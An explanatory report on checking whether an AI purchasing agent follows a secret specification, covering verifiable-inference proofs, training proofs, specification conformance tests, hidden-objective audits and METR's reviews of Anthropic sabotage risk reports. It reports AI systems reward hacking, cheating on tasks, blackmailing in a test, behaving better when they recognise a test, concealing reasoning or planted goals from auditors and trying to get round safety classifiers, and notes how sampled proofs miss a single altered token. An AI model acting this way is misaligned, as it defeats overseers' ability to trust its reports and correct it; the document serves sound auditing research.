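On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar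 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. It also proves the output of a modified model that uses whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers and round at every step. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the modified model or accept a looser check.

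FlashProve hides the model's weights, but the verifier needs the prompt, which the purchasing agent's developer wants to keep secret. The 64 clauses and the bids would probably also exceed the 1,024-token limit.

FlashProve's speed would be acceptable for a one-off audit of the text. If a language model examined each of the 64 clauses in a separate request of 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take about ten minutes at that speed. They would show that a known public model had found no clause that favours a seller. FlashProve would first need changes to hide the text instead of the weights. The verdict would also be no more reliable than it is in an enclave, because the developer could still test drafts on the public model beforehand.

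### FlashProve-Next and the hidden prompt

Song's FlashProve-Next is designed for services with hidden prompts. Song, an independent researcher, released the preprint and code in November 2026. It is not an Anthropic project, despite its name. All the results below are Song's own.

The provider publishes one commitment that covers the weights as the service uses them, the number formats, the hidden prompts and templates, and the rule for choosing each token. The prompts are in a separate part, so a new prompt doesn't require a new commitment to the weights. The provider must still repeat a setup proof, which took an hour for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Outsiders can see each update, so a developer that wants to hide when it revises its clauses would have to publish updates on a fixed schedule.

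The model runs as usual while the system records intermediate results. The provider then commits to the record and proves a random sample of it. The proof recalculates each sampled piece from its recorded inputs, allowing for the rounding error the provider declared in advance. Rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer, so the provider can keep its normal floating-point model.

#### What the samples can miss

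If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With Song's default threshold of one half and 105 checks, this probability is 2^-105. A provider that retries 2^64 times still has only a 2^-41 chance of escaping detection. Song applies 105 checks to each of three parts of the record, or 315 in all.

Song guarantees nothing below the threshold, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

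The default makes sense for catching a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, because nearly all of the computation is then wrong. The purchasing agent's developer might instead run the right model on the right prompt and then change one figure in a message to a seller. If it alters one token in a 300-token message, the probability that all 105 checks miss the change is (299/300)^105, or about 70%, and the developer can retry if a check catches it. Song states that the system does not protect against small changes of this kind.

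The proof checks the provider's hidden prompt more strictly, comparing all of it against the commitment, so adding a 65th clause would make the proof fail. Song tried 13 attacks on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, including a tampered prompt, and the verifier rejected all of them.

#### Overhead and assumptions

Song measured two full versions of the system on that small model.

| | Client supplies the random seed | No client involvement |
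|---|---|---|
| Checks per response | 153 | 315 |
| Time to generate the answer | 5.54 seconds | 3.84 seconds |
| Time to produce the proof | About 570 seconds | 3,878 seconds |
| Overhead | About 103 times | About 1,000 times |
| Size of the proof | 8 MiB | 150 MB |
| Time to verify | About 11 seconds | 12 seconds |

The second version ran on a weaker graphics card, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Its hidden prompt was also only 11 tokens long, while the purchasing agent's clauses would probably run to thousands. Song also proved answers from a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six checks, which is far too few for security.

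To limit the cost, Song suggests committing to every response and proving a random 1% of them, which would roughly double the cost of running the model. A developer that used the wrong prompt for one response would go undetected 99% of the time. If it did so for 300 responses, it would be caught about 95% of the time.

The security argument has several unproved parts. It depends on the hash function inside the proof behaving like an ideal one, a common assumption that nobody can prove for a real function. Song used a proof assistant to check much of the mathematics, but not the link between the software and the mathematical model. For the faster version, Song has not yet proved zero knowledge for the complete exchange, which is a serious gap for a developer whose main concern is secrecy.

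An honest provider also needs its hardware and software to keep rounding errors within the declared bounds. In Song's tests on two small models, a default setting in PyTorch, the common software for running models, produced errors up to 39 times those bounds in some operations. Errors beyond the bounds could make an honest provider's proofs fail. Whether a proof failed would depend on hidden values, so an outsider who sent enough requests could learn something about those values from the failures.

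Song fairly objects that secure hardware requires trust in the manufacturer's keys and firmware and works only on certain chips. But for the purchasing agent, it is the realistic choice today, because it slows the model by 3% to 15%, while a proof multiplies the cost by 100.

### Proving how a model was trained

A proof about an answer can show which weights produced it, but showing how another company arrived at those weights would require a proof of training. In the largest demonstration that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list, VeriLoRA proved a single step of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. The step used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Training a leading model takes millions of steps, each of which changes all the weights.

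Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that a different design could bring the added cost down to between 2% and 10%. Their blueprint works as follows:

1. Before training, the company commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the calculations in each training step.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results. A device controlled by the auditor hashes the traffic between the machines, so that the company can't invent a record of training that never took place.
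3. The auditor picks a training step and random entries from its results.
4. The company reruns the step and proves that these entries follow from the committed data and weights.

If 1% of the entries were wrong, an auditor who checked 4,605 at random would miss the error with a probability of 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. The estimate is low mainly because the company would store the weights as it went along and prove only the steps that the auditor picked.

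The blueprint is a proposal, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. They report that making the calculations exactly repeatable, the largest part of the estimated overhead, slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion parameters. But nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the weights, for a full language model in the number formats that graphics processors use. They call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that failing to solve it would force them to redesign the protocol.

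The bigger limitation for declared goals is that the blueprint covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Companies mostly teach a model to follow a behavioural specification afterwards, often through reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores given to its own answers. Extending the blueprint to that stage is another open problem. If a second model gives the scores, its training would need a proof as well.

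Even a complete proof of training would not show what the model had learned. A company could prove that it used exactly the committed data, but the model could still have learned from that data to prefer well-known brands. The blueprint could support a narrower claim, such as that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the training data. If the classifier looked for text promoting particular sellers, proving that claim would give sellers who deal with the purchasing agent some useful evidence.

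### Choosing a proof, secure hardware or an assessor

A zero-knowledge proof works best when a short program can decide the claim, and secure hardware works best when the computation is long. A person has to judge claims that depend on what words mean.

| Claim about the purchasing agent | Best method today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The spending limit is at most $50,000 | Proof | It compares two numbers and takes less than a second |
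| Each payment is within the committed limit | Proof, after someone has read the payment program | A faulty program also produces valid proofs |
| The winning bid had the lowest total cost | Proof | The formula is short and the losing bids stay secret |
| Every message came from an agent with the committed text | Secure hardware | A proof costs about 100 times as much as running the model |
| No clause favours a seller | Human assessor | Someone has to judge the effect of each clause |
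| The model has no undeclared preference | Human assessor, using behavioural tests | Neither the text nor a proof of the computation would reveal one |

The developer can combine the methods by using the same commitment for all of them. An assessor reads the 64 clauses and quotes the root in a signed statement. The hardware report shows that the running agent has the text with that root, and each payment proof also refers to it. A seller or bank can then check that the three roots match, which confirms that all the evidence concerns one text.

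## Testing whether the agent behaves as declared

Clause 23 of the purchasing agent's specification forbids it from disclosing a bid or its terms. A hardware report can show that this clause is in the prompt, but to learn whether the agent obeys it, an assessor has to put the agent in situations where it could disclose a bid and observe what it does.

### From a clause to a graded test

OpenAI has published a worked example of the method for its own Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how researchers picked 225 clauses and wrote 596 short conversations to test them, with help from models such as GPT-5. Each conversation has a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance in that case. In one conversation, a business has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so any reply other than one haiku fails.

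The researchers tested the rubrics too. They wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or non-compliant, and then scored the same answers with the rubric. If the verdicts differed, someone worked out whether the rubric, the automated grader or the human label was wrong. An assessor of a secret specification needs this step even more than OpenAI does, because sellers can't read the rubrics and spot a bad one.

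For clause 23, the assessor would list the ways the agent might reveal a bid. A seller could ask for the lowest offer so far, claim to be the buyer's auditor, or propose a 3% discount in return for a rival's delivery terms. The agent might also have to forward a document with another seller's price on page 6. In each case the assessor plants a distinctive price in the first bid, and a program searches everything the agent sends, including attachments, for that number. A person or a second model still has to read the messages for hints that don't contain the number. The agent's own report that it kept the bid confidential shouldn't count as evidence.

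Almost any recent model would refuse to reveal a rival's bid to a stranger, so passing the simplest of these tests is weak evidence that clause 23 has any effect. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic gets around this problem. An investigator model looks at 40 areas where Claude's constitution is specific enough to require something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do, and constructs situations that force a choice between the two. A clause telling the purchasing agent to wait two hours before any counter-offer would make a good test, because no model would do this by default.

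The assessor should also run the tests on a copy of the agent prompted to leak bids. If the tests catch only half of that copy's leaks, a clean score for the real agent is much weaker evidence that it doesn't leak bids.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says an outside evaluator's report should include the claim under test, the result, the tasks, the exact system (including its tools and safeguards), and the time and number of attempts allowed. The report should also explain how the evaluator looked for misleading results, such as those caused by reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut. The research organisation METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes due to reward hacking. The purchasing agent could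 likewise appear to choose the cheapest qualified bid every time by disqualifying all the cheaper ones. Someone should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

### What the assessor's access changes

An assessor who knows only the four declared goals can still test the agent against them. But if the agent rejects the cheapest bid in a simulated tender, an assessor who hasn't read its secret fraud rules can't tell whether it applied one correctly or favoured another seller.

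| The assessor has | Tests this allows | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| The declared goals and the agent | Tests of each declaration | Telling a violation from a secret exception |
| The whole specification as well | Tests of every clause, and of clauses that conflict | Finding preferences that the text does not mention |
| The model's internals or training data as well | Searches for such preferences in the model or in its training examples | Working out which of the many oddities found matter |

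Access to the whole text also lets the assessor look for contradictions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They gave the requests to 12 models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. When models that share a specification diverged, it was often a sign that clauses in the specification contradict each other or allow several readings.

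The purchasing agent's 64 clauses form 2,016 pairs, few enough for an assessor to examine them all with a model's help. For instance, a clause requiring the agent to press for the lowest price may conflict with the one forbidding false statements about rival bids. The assessor could give several models the full prompt and the same difficult negotiation, then see where their responses differ. These models have to run somewhere private, such as in an enclave.

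Reading the specification also has a drawback. An assessor with 64 clauses to test may spend the whole budget on them and neglect what the text leaves out. It would be sensible for some of the tests to come from a second person who has seen only the declared goals and a list of the developer's business interests.

### Conformance to published specifications

Three recent studies measured how well models follow public specifications. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed that, at minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification as judged by that same model. They had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each statement in three specifications, then collected answers from 16 models. Zhang and colleagues used part of their collection to test five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe ran OpenAI's in-house tests on six.

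| | Ahmed and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, Google's Sparrow rules | OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Test prompts | 2,360, with 20 for each statement | Samples of 1,000 value conflicts | 596 for 225 clauses |
| Grader | The company's own model; also an average of three companies' models | Majority of Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Thinking, median of five scores |
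| Result | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% | All five models passed on 76% of random conflicts, but on 18% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed most | From 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Agreement between graders | Close to chance among three human raters | About 70% between any two models | Rubrics checked against human labels, no rate given |

The percentages can't be compared across columns, and some are hard to interpret even within one. Google's 64% measures Gemini models against the rules for its older Sparrow chatbot, so it doesn't show that Google broke a promise about Gemini. Anthropic and Google had published only short statements, and Ahmed and colleagues added the explanations and examples that the judges used. In OpenAI's own tests, older models were at a disadvantage because the Spec had changed since their training. All the models in the first two studies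 are now well out of date.

OpenAI's later models did not improve further. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, while the older GPT-5 Thinking had scored 89%. With 596 prompts, the margin of error on a score of 87% is almost three percentage points either way, so the two Thinking models may not differ. GPT-5 Thinking's score is also a little doubtful because it was the grader, and Ahmed and colleagues found that two of their three judges slightly favoured their own answers. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in practice.

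### When graders disagree

A grader has to interpret a clause before judging whether an answer complies with it. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the model had to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. Ahmed and colleagues tested this statement with a scenario in which a user's friend had swallowed water and was unconscious beside a pool. Three models explained how to perform CPR, and every judge marked all three answers as violations. The judges applied the wording correctly, but a company would be unwise to train its model to score better on that test.

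Measures of agreement need care as well. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues paid three people to grade 60 answers and got kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 for the three pairs. They blame the fact that most answers were compliant. This is a real effect: two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree on 90.5% of them, so even 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05. But it also means that the 60 answers contain very little evidence that people can recognise a violation when they see one. The people agreed with the model judges at least as well as with each other, which is not much of a recommendation for either.

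Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among three graders with a version of kappa and got 0.42, which is usually described as moderate. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when the graders decided by majority vote, and in 49.4% when one grader's objection was enough for a failure. An attestation that gives a conformance rate without the rule for settling disputes could be off by a factor of five.

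Zhang and colleagues take a failure by all five models as a sign that the Spec is at fault, since five quite different answers ought to include an acceptable one. That is plausible, though models from one company may share a flaw from their training. If the specification is confidential, the assessor can ask the developer which reading of a clause it intended. The developer should have to answer before it sees the agent's results, because otherwise it can choose whichever reading the agent satisfied.

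### What 3,000 trials without a failure establish

The developer claims that in 3,000 negotiations with a planted price, no planted price reaches another seller. Suppose that the assessor runs the trials and finds no leak. If the agent leaks with probability *p* in each negotiation and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The assessor can rule out any leak rate that would make such a run very unlikely, for example less likely than α = 5%. The largest rate that survives is the solution of

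(1 − *p*)^*n* = α, which is *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

The confidence level is 1 − α, or 95% here. For *n* = 3,000 the bound is about 0.1%, so an agent with a perfect score could still leak in about one of every 1,000 negotiations. A manufacturer that runs 5,000 negotiations a year could have about five leaks a year from an agent that passed the test honestly.

If an agent commits no violations in *n* trials, the upper bound on its violation rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million clean negotiations. Ahmed and colleagues used 20 prompts per statement, and 20 clean trials are consistent with a violation rate as high as 14%. OpenAI's in-house test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, and even three clean conversations are consistent with a violation rate as high as 63% for that clause. Guo and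 Wolfe acknowledge this limitation when they call the test a low-resolution view of the whole Spec.

When a test allows some failures, the upper bound it gives on the true failure rate is higher than the observed rate. The developer also claims that at most two negotiations in 1,000 contain a false statement. If the assessor checks 1,000 negotiations and finds exactly two that do, the observed rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

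### Trials that resemble each other, or resemble nothing in practice

The bound assumes that each trial is a fresh random draw from the situations the agent will meet, but test trials seldom are. An assessor who needs 3,000 negotiations will probably write a few dozen scenarios and have a model produce variations on them. If there are 30 scenarios and the agent always behaves the same way within each, the assessor has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. The real figure will be somewhere in between. Repeating the same prompt adds no information if the agent has no randomness in its settings.

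The designers of a test also choose cases for a purpose. In SpecEval, the model that wrote the prompts saw the results of earlier ones and looked for more revealing ones. Ahmed and colleagues then picked prompts with a spread of good and bad scores, so the average partly reflects their selection. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it built certain tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's Model Spec tests have the opposite bias because they use simple everyday requests and don't try to trick the model. Neither kind of test measures how often violations occur in actual use.

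Some conditions are also hard to reproduce in a test. Chan mentions very long sessions, which may weaken a model's safeguards, and a purchasing agent can negotiate with one supplier for weeks. Models can often recognise a test and may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Developers can make a test less reliable by training on it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve the model's results on a separate, held-out assessment. The purchasing agent's developer could similarly add a clause to the specification for each test case it has seen, so it has to commit to the text before it sees the tests.

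The assessor can avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample from the agent's real negotiations. Random selection makes the draws independent even if the negotiations resemble each other, and the sample reflects how the agent is actually used. However, the result covers only past negotiations, and the sample can still miss a rare trigger. Suppose the agent leaks bids whenever a company owned by the developer takes part, which happens in one negotiation in 5,000. A sample of 3,000 would include no such case about 55% of the time, yet anyone bidding against that company would be certain to have their bid leaked. The assessor therefore needs both the random sample and simulated tenders designed around the developer's interests.

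Companies that run models already monitor real use on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring inside the company caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. 3,000 trials would be far too few to establish a rate this low. But the rate counts only what the monitor recognised, so a reader also needs to know what share of planted violations the monitor would catch.

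### Exercises with a planted goal

Testing for an undeclared aim is different because the tester has no clause to start from. Researchers have measured how well such testing works by hiding an aim in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated scoring system would reward, then had four teams investigate it without telling them this. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that access matters.

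AuditBench, the later set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, allows a more detailed comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training some models on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They used a milder and a tougher form of training against confession, and ran the automated investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

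The investigator did best when a helper model wrote many fragments of ordinary text for the model under test to continue, outside the usual chat format. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 87% of runs on document-trained models that had the milder training against confession, and in 83% of runs on those that had the tougher training. Models trained on demonstrations were much harder to investigate, and the tool's modest gains on them largely disappeared after the tougher training. A developer that wanted to hide a preference would presumably combine demonstrations with the tougher training, so the overall detection rate of 58% is probably too high for cases of deliberate deception.

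Five tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped only a little. On document-trained models with the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, but on models trained from demonstrations it stayed at about 34%. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced useful evidence, the investigator could neglect it, lose it among irrelevant signals or fail to turn it into a hypothesis. A better investigator might avoid these failures. None of these tools gave access to the training data, which the three successful teams in the earlier exercise had.

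Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it also had summaries from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. Unlike flattery, which shows up in almost any conversation, a preference for one supplier would appear only in a tender, and perhaps only when the bids were close.

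For that reason, the assessor of the purchasing agent should start with specific suspicions. If the developer owns shares in three sellers, the assessor can swap their names with those of other sellers on identical bids. This will reveal any consistent preference with fairly little effort, whether it comes from the prompt or the weights. An open-ended search is needed only for aims that nobody has thought of, and for such a search the success rates from these exercises are the best available guide.

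### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a seller puts the chance of a hidden goal at 5% before any investigation. The investigation finds such a goal 60% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If π is the starting probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result:

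P(goal | clean) = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

With these numbers, the probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9025), or about 2.2%, so the clean result has cut the seller's doubt by a little more than half. If the detection rate were 95%, the probability would fall to about 0.3%.

| Detection rate | Seller starts at 5% | Seller starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.5% | 22.7% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 15.3% |
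| 95% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

A clean result from a mediocre search does little to reassure a seller who already distrusts the developer. If the seller starts with a 30% probability that the agent has a hidden goal, a clean result from an investigation that finds 60% of hidden goals only lowers it to about one in seven. For the seller who starts at 5%, an alarm raises the probability to 39%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true and should be investigated further before anyone makes an accusation.

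The false-alarm rate in this example is an assumption. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. With ten guesses in each run, the investigator would probably do so very often.

An assessor could measure both rates for the agent in question. Someone else would prepare 20 copies of the agent with different planted preferences, mix them with unaltered copies, and give them to the assessor without labels. If the assessor found 12 of the 20, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but with so few copies the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. For the seller who starts at 5%, a clean result would then lower the probability to between 1% and 3.4%. Planted preferences may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arose by accident, and nobody has enough natural examples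 to check.

Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help, and a new method or a new kind of access is worth more. Two independent searches that each find 60% of hidden goals would reduce the 5% chance of a hidden goal to about 0.9%. But if the first search failed because the preference appears only in close tenders, a second search that never simulates a close tender will fail too.

### The developers' case

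Companies that train models are more optimistic about finding hidden aims than these figures suggest, and they have evidence that outsiders lack. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that if an early, highly capable system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before the harm occurs. The post presents this as a hypothesis that a larger safety plan relies on.

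The company also doesn't rely on a single search. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on experience with earlier models, possible sources of misalignment, monitoring of the training process, and the model's capabilities, including how well it can keep a secret. In the calculation above, such evidence can lower the starting probability as well as raise the chance of detection. If a company had searched its training data and found nothing that favoured particular suppliers, a seller would be right to start below 5%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports a review of training data, analyses of the model's internals, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and concludes that the overall alignment risk is very low.

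Most of this evidence comes from the company whose model is in question, and small details can change how much weight it deserves. The update on Mythos Preview described an exercise in which testers tried to defeat the monitoring of the model's training. Three days after publication, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a reader of the first version could not have noticed the error. There is also no agreed way yet for outsiders to produce better evidence. OpenAI's playbook covers tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but explicitly leaves open how third parties should evaluate claims about what a model is inclined to do. Most of the purchasing agent's declarations are claims of this kind.

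The optimistic hypothesis also concerns systems dangerous enough to cause unrecoverable harm, where a company has every reason to use all the techniques it knows. A preference that moves 2% of a manufacturer's orders to one supplier is far below that threshold, and the company that trained the model may never have looked for it.

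## What an assessor sees, signs and leaves out

A seller who relies on an assessment of the purchasing agent gets a short signed statement, not the 64 clauses or the test transcripts. The statement's value depends on what the developer showed the assessor, what the contract left out, and who could change the wording before publication.

### From contract to opinion

The contract names the claims to examine, the version of the agent and the conditions for a pass. A narrow scope can make a true statement misleading. For example, an assessor hired only to confirm that no clause names a seller can truthfully do so even if a clause favours one by location. The two sides should agree on the list of claims before testing starts, or the developer can drop any claim that fails.

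The contract then sets the terms of access. For the purchasing agent, the assessor would need to read all 64 clauses, probably on a machine in the developer's office that can't copy them. The assessor would also need a copy of the agent, a random sample of past negotiations, and time with the people who wrote the clauses. The assessor first recomputes the commitment.

In return, the assessor promises confidentiality. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contract terms that let assessors publish research only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

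METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and noted at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Lawyers can judge what is confidential, but a communications team usually reviews text for other reasons.

Once the assessor has a draft, the developer asks for redactions, and the assessor decides whether the conclusions still stand without the missing passages. Then the assessor signs an opinion. Financial auditors use four kinds:

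- An unqualified opinion accepts the client's statement.
- A qualified opinion accepts it except for a stated problem.
- An adverse opinion rejects it.
- A disclaimer gives no opinion, because the auditor could not get enough evidence.

An auditor whose client withholds important evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The same rule would suit AI assessments, where the developer often has a legitimate reason to withhold something but the reader still needs to know how that affected the assessment.

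### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants also examine statements other than company accounts, such as reports on carbon emissions. The main international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, sets out two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and signs a statement that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and signs only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

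An assessor who has read all 64 clauses can give reasonable assurance that none of them names a seller. The assessor can give at most limited assurance that the agent has no undeclared aim, because even good searches miss many planted aims. A seller should be suspicious of an assessor who signs a positive statement that the agent has no undeclared aim.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable models. The level depends largely on how much the auditor takes on the company's word.

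| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
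| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Access grows with the level and can include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep assessments rather than a single dated report, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated monitoring in between. Each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when any of them is no longer met.

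The scale implies that nobody can yet rule out deception by a whole company determined to mislead its auditor. The position is a little better for one agent with a secret prompt, because a commitment and a hardware report let the assessor check which text is running without taking the developer's word for it. The assessor still depends on the developer for other things, such as a complete list of the agents that deal with sellers.

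### What Anthropic showed METR

The best precedent for signing an opinion on partly secret material is a series of reviews that METR has written for Anthropic. Anthropic publishes reports on sabotage risk, the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reads the unredacted text and publishes its view. METR was assessing risk, not checking a secret specification or whether Claude follows one, but it had to solve the same procedural problem of judging an argument in public when readers can see only part of it.

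For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic supplied four kinds of unredacted material:

- the risk report itself
- a draft critique of it by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- sample data from earlier alignment tests
- the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not passed a threshold for dangerous autonomy

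The work took about ten weeks. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its conclusions would rest on. These included that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and that training had not directly punished the model for writing down reasoning about deception. METR published the list, but Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

Financial auditors collect similar written statements from a company's managers, and auditing standards treat these as necessary but never sufficient. One of Anthropic's answers, which may well have been an honest mistake, shows why. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure may learn to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and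 revised parts of the risk report.

METR wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially. One interview is weak evidence, but the arrangement was good because an employer that doesn't pick the witnesses has less control over what they say.

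Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It partly explained how it made the estimate, but METR could not directly verify the figure.

### How METR judged the redactions

METR checked four things about the redactions: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its public reasons were sound, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any removed text affected METR's disagreements. In 2025 the redactions were small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data. The public version marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers could treat the unmarked passages as complete.

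The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the computing estimate and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that these should stay secret but recommended summarizing them. The final report then mentioned that Anthropic had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of the differences.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic redacted five passages from the report and labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic withheld the fifth for public safety, and METR wanted the label to mention operational security as well. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR could make these modest criticisms only because it had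 access to the redacted text.

A review of redactions covers only what the developer wrote in the report before redacting it. Anthropic also gave METR information in private messages that never appeared in any version of the risk report, and METR did not judge whether the public should have had it. For the purchasing agent, the assessor should therefore list the subjects that came up only in private communication, even if the details have to stay confidential.

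### Where METR disagreed

Both times, METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low, but not with all of the reasoning. In 2025 it thought Opus 4 could in theory act on a misaligned aim almost instinctively, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely and didn't think it made the model a serious sabotage risk.

In March 2026 METR rated 15 claims, agreeing with ten and mostly agreeing with four. It marked the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, as "uncertain". This claim comes closest to what a seller wants to know about hidden goals. METR doubted it because the model may recognise that a test is artificial, and because Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so METR suspected there was more. METR had itself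 recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, against five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

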